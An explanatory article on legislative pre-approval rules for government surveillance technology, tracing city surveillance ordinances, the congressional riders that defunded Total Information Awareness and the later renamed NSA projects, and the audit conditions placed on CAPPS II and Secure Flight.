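# Legislative pre-approval for government use of AI, and how agencies get around it

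## What is a legislative pre-approval requirement?

The police department of Aurora, Colorado, spent nearly three years preparing to use software that matches a suspect's photograph against mugshots and pictures from the internet. Before starting, it asked the city council to approve the plan, and the council voted 5 to 2 in favor on 20 October 2025, according to Westword's *Aurora Approves Controversial AI Facial Surveillance*.

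A legislative pre-approval requirement is a legal rule that bars an agency from taking a specified step with a technology until a legislature or council approves it. In the United States, Congress has put these rules in spending laws, states in statutes, and cities in ordinances. Most apply to tools that police and security agencies use to identify, track or rank people.

A pre-approval requirement gives an agency a procedure for getting permission to use a technology, which a permanent ban does not, though the two can look alike on paper. Santa Cruz's *Surveillance technology ordinance* (2020) has a section headed as a prohibition on face recognition and predictive policing, but the council can lift the prohibition by resolution if it finds that the technology rests on validated, peer-reviewed research, protects civil rights and will not perpetuate bias. Oakland City Council's *Ordinance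 Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) combines both kinds of rule. It keeps the council approval requirement for surveillance tools in general and prohibits biometric surveillance and predictive policing outright.

Under a duty to report, the agency must explain itself but makes the decision alone. New York City's police must publish impact reports and policies on use, and take public comment, but they don't need a council vote. In Aurora, Colorado, police and council treated the state's procedure for facial recognition as one that ended in a council vote. Police Commander Chris Poppe told the council that state law required its approval, and Sentinel Colorado described the law the same way. But the procedure in the Colorado Revised Statutes' section *Notice of intent to use facial recognition service* contains no vote. An agency must file a notice, write an accountability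 report, hold at least three public meetings and post the final report 90 days before operational use.

Permission can also come from within the executive branch, such as from a governor's office or a city manager. This check may be demanding, but the official who gives permission is often also responsible for the agency's results. Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Facial Recognition* (2022) explains that a local police force in Colorado files its notice with the city council or county commission, while a state agency files with the governor's information technology office. In Berkeley, California, the city manager reviews surveillance proposals, but the Berkeley Municipal Code still requires the manager to get the council's approval of a use policy before going ahead.

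### The three main forms

A funding rider is a provision attached to a spending law that forbids the use of money for a stated purpose or sets conditions on its use. Congress passes riders in the annual acts that fund federal agencies, and they bind those agencies. A rider normally lasts for one fiscal year, which ends on 30 September in the federal government.

A moratorium is a temporary ban that ends on a set date or when lawmakers authorise the use. Any legislature or council can impose one on the bodies under its authority. Colorado's 2022 facial recognition act barred public schools from signing most new contracts for the technology until 1 July 2025. In September 2026 the council of New Bedford, Massachusetts, passed a temporary ordinance that kept the city's licence plate cameras shut down. Lennon (2026), in *City Council passes temporary ordinance continuing Flock shutdown*, reports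 that Councilor Shane Burgo did not want a permanent ban but wanted "tangible" regulation in the coming months. Once a set end date passes, an agency can use the technology even if lawmakers have never voted on it, whereas a moratorium that ends only on authorisation lasts until lawmakers act.

A surveillance ordinance is a local law that requires a public report, a use policy and a council vote before a city department acquires or uses surveillance technology. City councils and county boards pass these laws, which bind only their own departments and usually have no end date. *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), lists 19 local laws on police surveillance technology. All but New York City's and New Orleans's require a vote by the council or other governing board. Cities are still adopting surveillance ordinances. In August 2026, Urbana,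 Illinois, passed one that requires council approval of new police technology and databases (WAND-TV, *Urbana City Council passes sweeping surveillance tech regulations*).

### How a funding rider binds, and why it lapses

Under the US Constitution, no money may leave the Treasury unless Congress has appropriated it by law, so Congress can set terms on the money it grants. The most direct wording is that "none of the funds" in an account or bill may be used for a given purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Limitations in Appropriations Measures* describes this as one of two regular forms of limitation. A separate statute, the Antideficiency Act, prohibits spending that violates such a limitation, according to the same office's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*.

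A rider has the same legal force as any other statute. The rules of both chambers discourage members from writing general legislation into spending bills, but a member has to object while the bill is pending. Once the bill is law, the breach of the rules no longer matters, according to *The Legal Framework*, a chapter of the spending-law manual by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. Agencies ordinarily respect conditions in the committee reports that accompany a spending bill, but those conditions are not binding unless the act itself incorporates them (Stiff 2021, *Regular Appropriations Acts*).

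Riders lapse because courts presume that Congress intended everything in a regular spending act to last only as long as the funding, which is one year. Congress can overcome this presumption with what lawyers call words of futurity, most commonly "hereafter". One court refused to treat "hereinafter" as an equivalent, because it refers only to what follows in the same document. Another declined to give even "hereafter" permanent effect, because that would have repealed another provision of the same act. Courts also take the yearly re-enactment of a rider as a sign that Congress meant each version to last only a year.

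This is awkward for pre-approval rules, which are naturally written with the word "until". Stiff cites a 2018 case about a spending act that told the Army Corps of Engineers to identify wetlands with a 1987 manual until it adopted a new one. The court held that the instruction was still temporary. By that reasoning, a rider that bars a system "until Congress authorises it" may expire on 30 September even if Congress has never authorised the system, unless other wording carries the rider forward. Any law the rider had suspended then comes back into force.

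A rider limited to "this Act" does not cover money that the agency receives under a different spending act. The phrase "this or any other Act" extends the rider to that money, but only for the same fiscal year. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, decided in 1986 that the phrase, as used in a moratorium on testing anti-satellite weapons, covered other money available in fiscal year 1986 but did not make the moratorium permanent. To make a rider permanent as well, Congress has to add wording such as "with respect to any fiscal year". GAO's example is a 2006 provision, worded in that way, that restricts disclosure of a federal database of firearms traces.

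### The seven parts of a clause

The practical effect of a pre-approval clause depends on which step it forbids, which technology it covers, which agency it binds, who gives approval, what exceptions it allows, how long it lasts and what remedy it provides.

A pre-approval requirement may forbid an agency to fund, acquire, test, deploy, use or share a system without legislative approval. Deployment means using a system in the agency's real work, where its output can affect people, so a clause that forbids only deployment leaves the agency free to buy the system and experiment with it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns for surveillance ordinances, requires approval much earlier in its model text, *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2024). Under that text, a department needs a council vote before it applies for a grant, accepts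 a donated system, borrows one or invites bids.

Drafters can define the technology by name, by what it does, or both. Because names are easy to change, some laws include a successor clause, which extends a restriction to renamed, replacement or component programs. The ACLU model defines surveillance technology by capability and lists examples, including software that analyses data from other surveillance tools. It also lets a department skip a new vote when a product does not differ significantly in capability from one the council has already approved, so someone has to judge which differences are significant.

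A rule that binds one agency may still let it ask another body for results. A third-party clause extends the restriction to results obtained from another agency, a company or a private person. Berkeley's code is less strict. Police who receive evidence that may have come from face recognition do not violate the ordinance if they did not intentionally solicit it.

The approver may be Congress, a state legislature or a council, and the form of approval varies from a full statute to a simple resolution. Three kinds of exception recur:

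- A test exception lets an agency research, test or pilot a system before it has approval to deploy it. Colorado exempts state agencies that use facial recognition solely for research, provided that the use does not affect decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on individuals.
- A grandfather clause lets an agency keep using what it had before the law took effect. The ACLU model allows this only briefly: a department must start the approval process within 120 days and must stop using the tool if the council has not approved it within 180 days of the submission.
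- An exigency exception allows unapproved use in an emergency, usually with a duty to report afterwards.

Remedies for breaching the requirement can include a lawsuit, a fine or the exclusion of evidence from court. The ACLU's model bill provides for all three, with fines of up to $2,500 for each knowing violation.

Pittsburgh's 2020 law requires city entities to get council approval before they acquire or use facial recognition or predictive policing, except in "an emergency situation", according to the local news site PublicSource. NACDL says the law does not affect data available through other government entities.

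| Part | Pittsburgh, 2020 |
|---|---|
| Step forbidden | Acquiring or using |
| Technology | Facial recognition and predictive policing |
| Agency bound | City entities, including the Bureau of Police |
| Approver | City council |
| Exceptions | Emergencies; data available through other government entities |
| Duration | Open-ended |
| Remedy | NACDL lists no right to sue, though it lists one for many other cities |

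The approval rule itself is firm, but the lower rows of the table show two weaknesses in the law. A department could rely on another government's data, and a resident has no obvious way to enforce the law.

### The technologies

Retrospective facial recognition means searching a stored image of a face against a database after the event. In Aurora's plan, an investigator takes a still from a source such as a doorbell camera, and the software compares it with a collection of faces and returns a list of possible matches. A trained operator reviews the list, a colleague checks the result and a supervisor approves it before it reaches a detective. The department chose Lumen, which holds mugshots from Colorado jails, and Clearview AI, which gathers pictures from social media and the wider internet. Colorado law does not accept a match alone as grounds for arrest, but police may treat it as one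 anyway. Sentinel Colorado cites the case of Randal Quran Reid, who spent six days in jail in Georgia after a false match.

Live facial recognition scans the faces of people passing a camera and immediately compares them with a watch list. The matching is much the same as in a search of a still image, but the live system examines everyone who walks by, and officers may act on an alert within minutes. Lawmakers often treat the two uses differently. New Orleans's 2022 ordinance let police submit still images after violent crimes but prohibited real-time surveillance and automated alerts, according to Biometric Update.

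Predictive policing software forecasts where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. Place-based programs typically rank areas for patrol using past crime reports, while person-based programs score individuals on information such as their arrest records. Both kinds of data partly reflect where police have looked before, which is why Santa Cruz set a condition about perpetuating bias.

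A licence plate reader is a camera system that records passing number plates and makes them searchable. Police in Denver use the cameras to track stolen cars and solve crimes. The system also logs drivers who aren't suspected of anything, so the disputes are mostly about how long the records are kept and who else can search them. Denver's mayor renegotiated the city's deal with the supplier, Flock Safety, after public pressure over sharing the records.

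Passenger risk scoring software compares air travellers' booking and identity details with government or commercial records before they fly, and assigns each passenger a score or category. This helps determine who gets extra screening and who may not board.

### The case for and against

The main argument for prior approval is that systems are hard to withdraw once an agency has bought them. By then the agency has signed a contract and trained its staff, and the police can point to cases the system helped solve. In September 2020 Detroit's council approved a two-year, $220,000 maintenance contract for facial recognition that the police were already using, despite a sustained campaign against it (Michigan Public, *Detroit City Council passes police facial recognition contract*, 2020). Denver's council voted 7–6 to replace Flock's license plate readers with 50 from Axon, fewer than half the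 number Flock had installed (Denver7, *Denver City Council narrowly approves Axon contract to replace Flock cameras*).

Neither vote proves that the councils were trapped, since a majority may have found the tools useful, and New Bedford's shutdown shows that a city can switch off cameras it already has. The evidence better supports the claim that a pre-approval rule changes who has to make the case. City of Berkeley's *Adopt an Ordinance Amending Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 2.99* (2019) describes a duty on the city to establish in advance why a proposed tool is in the public interest. Without such a rule, critics must assemble a majority against a system already in use.

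The main argument against prior approval is that it causes delay and forces a judgment before the evidence is available. Rosenzweig (2003), then at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, made this argument to Congress in *Congress Should not Prematurely Short-Circuit the Total Information Awareness Program*, when the Senate voted to bar deployment of that Pentagon data-analysis project without specific authorisation. Rosenzweig pointed out that the research was at too early a stage for anyone to assess what it might achieve. A determined minority could keep the ban in place by blocking the authorising law. Rosenzweig also expected domestic agencies to hold back from legitimate joint work for fear of breaching the rule.

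The objection about minorities is stronger in Congress, where an authorisation must pass two chambers, than in a city council, where a single majority vote can decide it. Aurora's police did not complain about delays. Poppe called the department's preparation "deliberate and paced" and said the state law had given it a framework to move forward.

Rosenzweig agreed that elected representatives should approve a program of this kind before anyone implements it, but disagreed about what should happen while they decide. Rosenzweig wanted Congress to declare that it intended to examine the technology before domestic use, without prohibiting that use in the meantime. Under that wording, the executive could have gone ahead if Congress never made a decision.

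## What happened when Congress allowed research on Total Information Awareness but not its use?

Congress did not take Rosenzweig's advice. In February 2003 it let research on Total Information Awareness (TIA) continue if the Pentagon delivered a report, but barred federal agencies from using the results without specific authorisation. In September it cut off the program's funding, except for intelligence tools described in a classified document. Parts of the research then moved, under new names, to an office at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

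### What the Pentagon was building

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) develops technology for the Pentagon and hands it to other agencies to use. In January 2002 it set up the Information Awareness Office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser.

Total Information Awareness started from the idea that terrorists preparing an attack leave records. They apply for visas, rent cars and buy plane tickets, and these lawful acts may together reveal a plot. The motivating example, according to the National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), was the September 11 hijackers, who had taken flying lessons without much interest in take-off or landing and had paid cash for one-way tickets. DARPA wanted software that would search huge collections of transactions for such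 patterns and identify the people involved.

TIA was meant to combine many separate tools, including programs for searching data, translating languages and mapping links between people. DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) listed targets that included a warning within an hour of a triggering event. The president's budget proposed $53.8 million over three fiscal years for integration alone. The tools had separate budgets, such as $50.8 million for Genoa II, software to help teams of analysts and officials reason together about threats.

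Private companies held most of the records such a system would need, and those records covered most Americans. In a column quoted in Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency*, William Safire warned that every credit card purchase, prescription and website visit would end up in one government database. Poindexter's part in the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s made the program harder to defend. In May 2003 DARPA renamed it Terrorism Information Awareness, explaining that the original name had given the impression that the program would compile dossiers on citizens.

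Defenders replied that the government would search only information it had lawfully collected. This did not reassure Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, because, as he told the Senate, the government can lawfully obtain just about any piece of information about any citizen (Wyden 2003, *Intelligence Authorization*).

### Section 111: a report for research, a vote for use

The Senate unanimously adopted Wyden's amendment to the 2003 spending bill in January. It became section 111 of one division of the act, which took effect on 20 February 2003. The section, in the U.S. Congress' *108th Congress Public Law 7*, sets separate conditions for research and for use.

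Research money would stop after 90 days unless the Secretary of Defense, the Attorney General and the Director of Central Intelligence jointly sent Congress a report. The report had to include an explanation of each project's spending and schedule, target dates for deployment, and an assessment of the system's likely value and its effect on civil liberties. The president could continue the funding without a report by certifying that the deadline was impracticable and that stopping the research would endanger national security. The research could continue without Congress approving the report or even finding it adequate.

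The condition on use was much stricter. Once the research made it possible to deploy TIA or any component, no federal agency could deploy it, or transfer it to another agency, until two things had happened:

- The Secretary of Defense had notified Congress, describing each element, how the agency would use it and which data it would search.
- Congress had passed a specific authorisation and a specific appropriation for that deployment.

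An agency therefore could not rely on its general counterterrorism budget. Deployment was exempt if it supported lawful military operations abroad, or if it supported lawful foreign intelligence activities conducted wholly against people who were not "United States persons". That legal term covers permanent residents as well as citizens.

Congress had changed this exemption before passing the law. *SA 59. Submitted by Senator Wyden* would have given the Pentagon 60 days to report and exempted foreign intelligence activities that were "wholly overseas" or wholly against non-United States persons. The final law extended the deadline and dropped "wholly overseas", so the exemption no longer covered operations abroad that also targeted Americans.

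Section 111 also covered related and successor programs anywhere in the Department of Defense, plus any component that the department had transferred elsewhere in the government. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, so a project moved there under a new name would still have fallen under the definition.

It is less clear how long the section lasted. Its ban on deployment lacks the word "hereafter", which would have carried it past the fiscal year. But the ban applies "if and when" research makes deployment possible, which could take years, and the printed law marks the section as a note to the permanent code. A lawyer could cite these features to argue that the section outlasted the fiscal year, but they don't settle the question.

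### The report and the audit

DARPA delivered the report on 20 May 2003, so the research could go on. In it, DARPA proposed no changes to the law and promised a legal review before any agency deployed the tools. Tests used only artificial data or foreign intelligence and counterintelligence that the government already lawfully held. DARPA called its analysis of the privacy issues tentative because most of the work was still research.

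The tests were nevertheless close to real intelligence work. The Army Intelligence and Security Command ran the test network's main site, and DARPA wanted the arrangement to "directly and immediately" improve the work of analysts facing current threats. The report gave fiscal year 2007 as TIA's target date for deployment, but the schedule for 2003 to 2005 included using the technology with "real-world data and real users to solve real-world problems".

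If analysts acted on the results, the tests were a form of deployment. But Section 111 did not define deployment, and its exemptions would have covered much of what Army intelligence did against foreign targets. The schedule suggests that the distinction between testing and deployment was unclear, but it doesn't prove that anyone broke the law.

In December 2003, the Department of Defense Inspector General published *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), a review requested by Senators Chuck Grassley, Chuck Hagel and Bill Nelson. The auditors also found that DARPA was developing the technology and moving it into an operational environment at the same time. They concluded that it should therefore have carried out a privacy impact assessment, a written analysis of how a system will handle personal information. The NSA, the Central Intelligence Agency and six other organisations were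 taking part in the tests or planned to. DARPA had also discussed participation with the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), but had no formal agreement with any agency outside the Department of Defense.

DARPA's director replied that no rule required an assessment, and that the agency was not building a system for domestic law enforcement. The auditors pointed out that senior Pentagon officials had publicly described plans to give successful tools to law enforcement. The director also acknowledged that any domestic police use would need approval from Congress. That is some evidence that the authorisation rule affected at least what agency officials thought they could do without asking.

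The auditors set out to examine the controls in DARPA's development contracts, so their findings did not test compliance with section 111. They did not conclude that anyone had violated privacy policy.

### Section 8131: a ban with a classified exception

By the time the audit came out, Congress had closed the program. The House bill of July 2003 still regulated deployment, as the Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003) shows, but the Senate wanted to end the funding. That summer senators discovered that Poindexter's office was also planning an online market where people could bet on future events, including terrorist attacks. The Pentagon cancelled the market in July, and Poindexter resigned in August. Wyden said the discovery gave him another reason to keep pressing, according to Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information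 Awareness*.

Writing for the Heritage Foundation in *Senate Should Restore TIA Funding*, Rosenzweig, Scardaville and Nguyen (2003) objected that the Senate was ending the research before anyone could judge it. They also found the bill contradictory because it required congressional approval to deploy a finished system but withheld the money to finish it. They accepted prior approval for tools that search commercial data to investigate people, but thought it unnecessary for tools that help agencies share intelligence they already hold.

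The Heritage paper makes a good point about timing. Congress had asked for an assessment of the program's likely value, received a tentative one, and withdrew the money four months later without waiting for results. The scandal over the betting market had no bearing on whether the pattern searches worked. Researchers on the project mostly blamed DARPA, telling a Pentagon advisory committee that the agency had explained the uses and safeguards badly (Nextgov's *Researchers still defending terror program* (2003)). But according to the Heritage paper, early TIA tools were already helping Army intelligence share information during field tests. That made the tools look more useful but weakened the claim that Congress was dealing only with research.

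The Senate's position mostly prevailed. Section 8131 of the 2004 defence spending act, the U.S. Congress' *108th Congress Public Law 87*, begins by barring funds from "this or any other Act" for TIA. Its successor clause covers the program under either name, any successor funded by any federal department, and the individual components DARPA had developed.

The same sentence makes an exception to the ban for a program "hereby authorized" for "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence". The public text leaves the program's description to a classified annex and says its money comes from the National Foreign Intelligence Program, the budget for the intelligence agencies.

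Congress also barred agencies from using the program's money to deploy the tools, except in lawful military operations abroad or certain foreign intelligence activities. The foreign intelligence exemption was wider than the one in section 111. Both exemptions covered activities conducted wholly overseas, but within the United States the new law protected only citizens, while section 111 had also protected permanent residents.

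| | Wyden's draft, January 2003 | Section 111, February 2003 | Section 8131, September 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Stops after 60 days without a report or presidential certification | Stops after 90 days without a report or presidential certification | No money, except for the program in the classified annex |
| Deployment | Needs notice, authorisation and appropriation | Needs notice, authorisation and appropriation | No money for deploying the annex tools, outside the exemptions |
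| Exempt foreign intelligence | Wholly overseas, or wholly against non-United States persons | Wholly against non-United States persons | Wholly overseas, or wholly against non-citizens |
| Successor clause | Defense Department successors and transferred components | Defense Department successors and transferred components | Successors in any federal department, and DARPA's components |

In the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), House and Senate negotiators told DARPA to close the Information Awareness Office immediately. They allowed four of its projects to continue at DARPA, covering the detection of biological attacks, two kinds of wargaming, and automatic processing of foreign speech and text. Genoa II was not one of the four. They said the agreement did not restrict the foreign intelligence program's use of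 processing, analysis and collaboration tools.

President Bush signed the act on 30 September 2003 but objected to its references to classified annexes. Bush (2003), in *Statement on Signing the Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004*, said that the annex was not part of the act, so Congress had not enacted it in the way the Constitution requires. He said the executive branch would treat the references as "advisory in effect". The president had a constitutional point about secret law, but his position meant that the administration did not consider itself bound by the only detailed description of what the exception in section 8131 covered.

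### Basketball and Topsail

In February 2006, the reporter Shane Harris wrote in National Journal that two of the projects had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a research office at NSA headquarters that served mainly the NSA. He drew on internal documents and intelligence sources.

The more important of the two was the Information Awareness Prototype System, the core architecture that tied the TIA tools together. Hicks & Associates, a consulting firm owned by the defence contractor SAIC, won a $19 million contract in late 2002 to build it. After Congress withdrew the funding, the Hicks executive Brian Sharkey emailed subcontractors that a new sponsor would let them "continue much of our previous work". The sponsor was ARDA, and the project was renamed Basketball. Another employee reminded staff to refer to TIA as terminated.

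The contract language links Basketball to the TIA prototype. Basketball was described in a public Pentagon document on fiscal year 2004 agreements as a "closed-loop, end-to-end prototype system" that would give early warning and support decisions. Harris found exactly the same description in the 2002 contract documents for the TIA prototype. The inspector general's auditors had also listed an agreement with nearly that title among the four DARPA awarded for TIA's architecture, which supports the match independently of Harris's unnamed sources. According to the 2004 document, Basketball was fully funded until at least September of that year and was being tested at a centre run jointly by ARDA and SAIC.

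Genoa II became Topsail, and in October 2005 SAIC received a $3.7 million contract under the new name to develop tools that would help teams of analysts and policy staff anticipate and pre-empt terrorist threats. The contract announcement repeated earlier descriptions of Genoa II almost word for word. By the time Harris published the story, a spokesman for the Air Force laboratory that administered the contracts said Topsail was being cancelled for lack of funds.

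That same month, Wyden asked officials at a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing whether several of Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence agencies. Neither John Negroponte, the Director of National Intelligence, nor Robert Mueller, the head of the FBI, knew. Michael Hayden, Negroponte's deputy and a former director of the NSA, asked to answer in closed session. Harris took this to mean yes, but Hayden's reply is not public.

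### Did the agencies defy Congress?

The renaming and the officials' answers suggest that the agencies were hiding something from lawmakers. So does the Defense Department's statement in March 2004 that it had not shared the technology it researched for TIA (The Washington Times, 2004). That statement is hard to reconcile with Harris's account, unless officials did not count a move to the NSA, which is part of the department, as sharing.

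The successor clause also appears to fit Basketball closely. The project continued the core of TIA, with the same contractor and the same description, during the fiscal year when section 8131 was certainly in force. Without the exception for the annex program, the clause would have made that year's spending on the project illegal, whatever its name.

But Congress wrote an exception, and there is good evidence that lawmakers meant some TIA work to continue under it. As Congress passed the bill, Fox News reported in *Pentagon Terror Surveillance Project Sharply Trimmed* that comments by Senate aides and the conference report indicated that negotiators had moved some of the software research and tools to other agencies for foreign intelligence. Secrecy News (2003) also pointed out that comparable research at ARDA would continue. Wyden told Government Executive that TIA was "no more", but in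 the same interview he accepted the exception on the understanding that nobody would spy on law-abiding Americans at home.

Within months, the Associated Press story *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies* (Sniffen, 2004) reported that congressional, federal and research officials had confirmed that some projects had gone to intelligence offices. Congress had also left alone a separate $64 million ARDA research program that used some of the same researchers. In the CBS News version of the story, Steven Aftergood, who tracked intelligence policy at the Federation of American Scientists, said the congressional action looked "like a shell game".

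The evidence therefore suggests that Congress authorised a continuation, though not necessarily every project that continued. If the annex described the work that became Basketball and Topsail, the agencies did what the law allowed. If it did not, the spending on Basketball in fiscal year 2004 broke the law. The new names aren't evidence either way, because the successor clause applied regardless of name. Secrecy is enough to explain them, since Harris's sources said the programs' identities were classified.

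Topsail's 2005 contract may not have needed the exception, because the ban seems to have expired on 30 September 2004 unless Congress renewed it. Section 8131 applied to money in "this or any other Act", a phrase that does not by itself keep a rider in force after the fiscal year ends. Government Executive, however, had described the program as permanently dead.

Section 111 could still have applied to both projects if it was permanent. But it banned transfers only once research had produced something an agency could deploy, so the Pentagon could argue that it had transferred unfinished research. It could also argue that "hereby authorized" in section 8131 was the specific authorisation that section 111 required, at least for the projects in the annex.

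Even if the agencies complied fully, the public lost most of the benefit of section 111, which required a detailed account of each tool and its data before Congress voted on deployment. Under section 8131, Congress approved a program in one clause and put the description where voters could not read it. The National Research Council concluded that the intervention had driven data mining at the Pentagon out of public view and weakened the debate over its limits. The council relied on Harris's article for its account of the transfer, so it doesn't independently confirm that the transfer happened. It also wrote that the change freed the work from its earlier statutory restrictions, which is an overstatement because section 8131 kept limits on deployment.

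The harm to privacy research was clearer. *Data mining continues amid privacy concerns* (Sniffen, 2004) reports that work on the two most advanced privacy protections for the tools ended while data-mining research continued. One was a "privacy appliance" that would have sat between analysts and private databases, hidden identities from anyone not authorized to see them, and kept a permanent record of searches.

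Nobody has publicly established whether agencies obeyed the ban on domestic use. The NSA was then eavesdropping without warrants on some people in the United States under a program authorised by President Bush, and NSA staff knew about the TIA research. Harris found no document showing that the NSA used TIA tools in that program. Robert Popp, Poindexter's former deputy, said the agency had not done so as part of the TIA research, but he could not say whether it had done so separately. It is also unclear what the annex contained about each project, whether Basketball continued after September 2004, and whether the projects kept any of their privacy protections after the move.

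## Can a spending law hold a system back until an auditor is satisfied?

President Bush signed a spending law on 1 October 2003, the day after he signed the act that closed Total Information Awareness. The spending law barred the Department of Homeland Security from deploying CAPPS II, a program for rating airline passengers, until GAO reported that the system met eight conditions. The department cancelled CAPPS II ten months later. Its replacement, Secure Flight, was subject to ten conditions. It began operating in January 2009, the same month GAO found that the department had wrongly certified five of those conditions.

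### From CAPPS II to Secure Flight

In the late 1990s, airlines began using the first Computer-Assisted Passenger Prescreening System (CAPPS), which compares booking details with a set of characteristics to pick passengers for extra screening. The airlines also checked names against two government watch lists. A match with the No-Fly list keeps a passenger off the plane, while a match with the Selectee list leads to a closer search.

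In March 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress had created after the September 11 attacks, started work on CAPPS II, a more ambitious version that it would run itself. CAPPS II would have drawn on government and private databases to establish each passenger's identity and assign a risk level. The ACLU's *Legislation mandating GAO report on CAPPS II* (2004) reproduces the clause that held it back, section 519 of the 2004 homeland security spending act.

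GAO reviewed CAPPS II in February 2004, and the department then did its own review. In July the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, recommended that the government take over name matching from the airlines. The airlines' lists left out some suspects because of concerns about sharing intelligence with private firms and foreign countries, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (March 2005). The department cancelled CAPPS II in August, partly over privacy, and TSA designed Secure Flight mainly to do the narrower job of matching names.

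Congress wanted the new system but did not trust TSA to decide when the system was ready. The Congressional Research Service points out that in 2004 Congress passed one law that required TSA to take over the matching and another that withheld the money to deploy any system to do it.

### The ten conditions

The second of these laws was the 2005 homeland security spending act, printed as the U.S. Congress' *108th Congress Public Law 334*. Section 522 barred the department from spending money to deploy Secure Flight "on other than a test basis" until GAO reported that:

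1. Passengers whom TSA delays or keeps off a flight can appeal and correct wrong information.
2. Errors in the underlying databases will not cause a large number of false positives, meaning innocent passengers whom the system flags.
3. TSA has stress-tested the search tools, shown that they are accurate, and shown that the system can accurately predict which passengers may be a threat.
4. The Secretary of Homeland Security has set up an internal oversight board.
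5. TSA has built in enough safeguards to reduce opportunities for abuse.
6. Substantial security measures protect the system from hackers and other intruders.
7. TSA has adopted policies for effective oversight of how staff use the system.
8. The system's technical architecture raises no specific privacy concerns.
9. TSA has made adjustments for states with unusual air transport needs, whose residents might otherwise regularly face extra screening.
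10. TSA has appropriate estimates of the system's lifetime cost, along with spending and program plans.

The first eight came from the CAPPS II clause. A later clause extended the rule to any follow-on program that any part of the department planned to use on air passengers.

Section 522 also barred TSA from using passenger data from the tests to screen anyone or keep anyone off a flight, except when a name matched a watch list. The 2004 act had no such exception, so the new wording let a test affect a real passenger. Another subsection barred funds to develop or test "algorithms assigning risk to passengers" whose names were not on government watch lists. This was hard to reconcile with the third condition, which still required accurate predictions about passengers, as if Congress were dealing with CAPPS II.

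Bush objected to giving GAO this power. In his *Statement on Signing the Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2004*, Bush (2003) said that the executive branch would treat the CAPPS II clause as advisory because it let an agent of Congress prevent the implementation of a law. He relied on *INS v. Chadha*, a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court held that a single chamber of Congress cannot overrule an executive decision. He made the same objection to section 522 in his *Statement on Signing the Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2005* (Bush, 2004). A defender of the clause could answer that Congress had no duty to fund the system and had written the conditions into a statute the president signed.

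The following year Congress gave the department a formal part in the decision. Section 518 of the 2006 act (U.S. Congress, *109th Congress Public Law 90*) froze the money until the Secretary certified, and GAO reported, that all ten conditions "have been successfully met". GAO had to report within 90 days of the certification and continue its reviews until it could confirm that all ten had been met.

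### From the first audit to the last

TSA expected to start deploying Secure Flight early in 2005, according to Route Fifty's *TSA unveils new passenger prescreening program* (2004). When GAO reported in March 2005, TSA had met only the condition about an oversight board. It now planned to start with two airlines in August, but it had not yet designed the procedures for its stress tests.

The system was still not ready a year later. Berrick (2006), in *Aviation Security*, told a Senate committee on GAO's behalf that its development had been "ad hoc". Officials had declared the design phase complete before specifying in detail what the system needed to do. Tests of the connections between agencies had used dummy data, and TSA had not issued the privacy notices for the working system, so its privacy protections could not be assessed. TSA acknowledged that it had not followed a disciplined process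 and said it was replanning the program. In February 2008 GAO found the work more rigorous but still saw problems with performance tests, security and cost estimates.

The department certified all ten conditions on 24 September 2008. GAO then compared the program's documents with federal guidance and best practice on each condition. In *Aviation Security* (2009), GAO graded a condition "generally achieved" if TSA had completed all the key activities, and "conditionally achieved" if TSA had completed some and had a definite plan for the rest.

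| Date | Status of the ten conditions |
|---|---|
| March 2005 | GAO: one addressed, nine under way |
| 24 September 2008 | Department certifies all ten |
| 7 January 2009 | GAO: five generally not achieved |
| Late January 2009 | GAO: six generally achieved, three conditionally achieved, one not achieved |
| April 2009 | GAO: nine generally achieved, one conditionally achieved |
| April 2010 | GAO: all ten generally achieved |

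### What the auditor added

ACLU's *CAPPS II Section of HR 2115, the "Century of Aviation Reauthorization Act"* (2004) reproduces a clause from another law of the period, which barred TSA from using CAPPS II until a senior Homeland Security official, rather than an auditor, certified to Congress that it met a similar list of conditions. Under a rule like that, Secure Flight would have met its last legal requirement in September 2008. But GAO's staff told Congress in January that TSA had not shown Secure Flight was ready to operate.

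The finding also led TSA to take further action within weeks, and GAO raised the agency's grades at the end of January. When GAO sent the department a draft report in March, TSA did more work and supplied documents on four conditions, and the grades rose again. Some of this was probably paperwork for things TSA had already done. But an agency that certifies itself has less reason to produce that paperwork, and Congress could not have judged the certification without it.

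But GAO did not apply the law as strictly as it was written. The 2006 wording froze the money until GAO reported that all ten conditions were met. In late January 2009, when four had still not been met, GAO concluded that TSA had done enough to begin initial operations, as GAO (2010) recounted. Its 2009 report describes the Secretary's certification as the step required before deployment, and GAO's own duty as continuing review. Unless Congress had loosened the wording by then, the system started before the statute allowed, with GAO's agreement.

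There was a reasonable case for doing so, because the condition that took longest concerned cost and schedule estimates, which GAO said did not affect whether the system was ready to operate. But by the time GAO passed the estimates in April 2010, TSA expected to finish taking over domestic flights the next month. The final condition therefore didn't hold the system back, though it did produce better accounts for a program with an estimated lifetime cost of $1.36 billion.

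Several of the conditions also needed interpretation before anyone could audit them. The eighth required that the system raise no specific privacy concerns. It is hard to imagine a passenger database that meets that test, so GAO examined how TSA had addressed the Fair Information Practices, a widely recognised set of privacy principles. This gave TSA a standard it could meet, but it also meant that GAO determined what the condition required in practice as much as Congress did.

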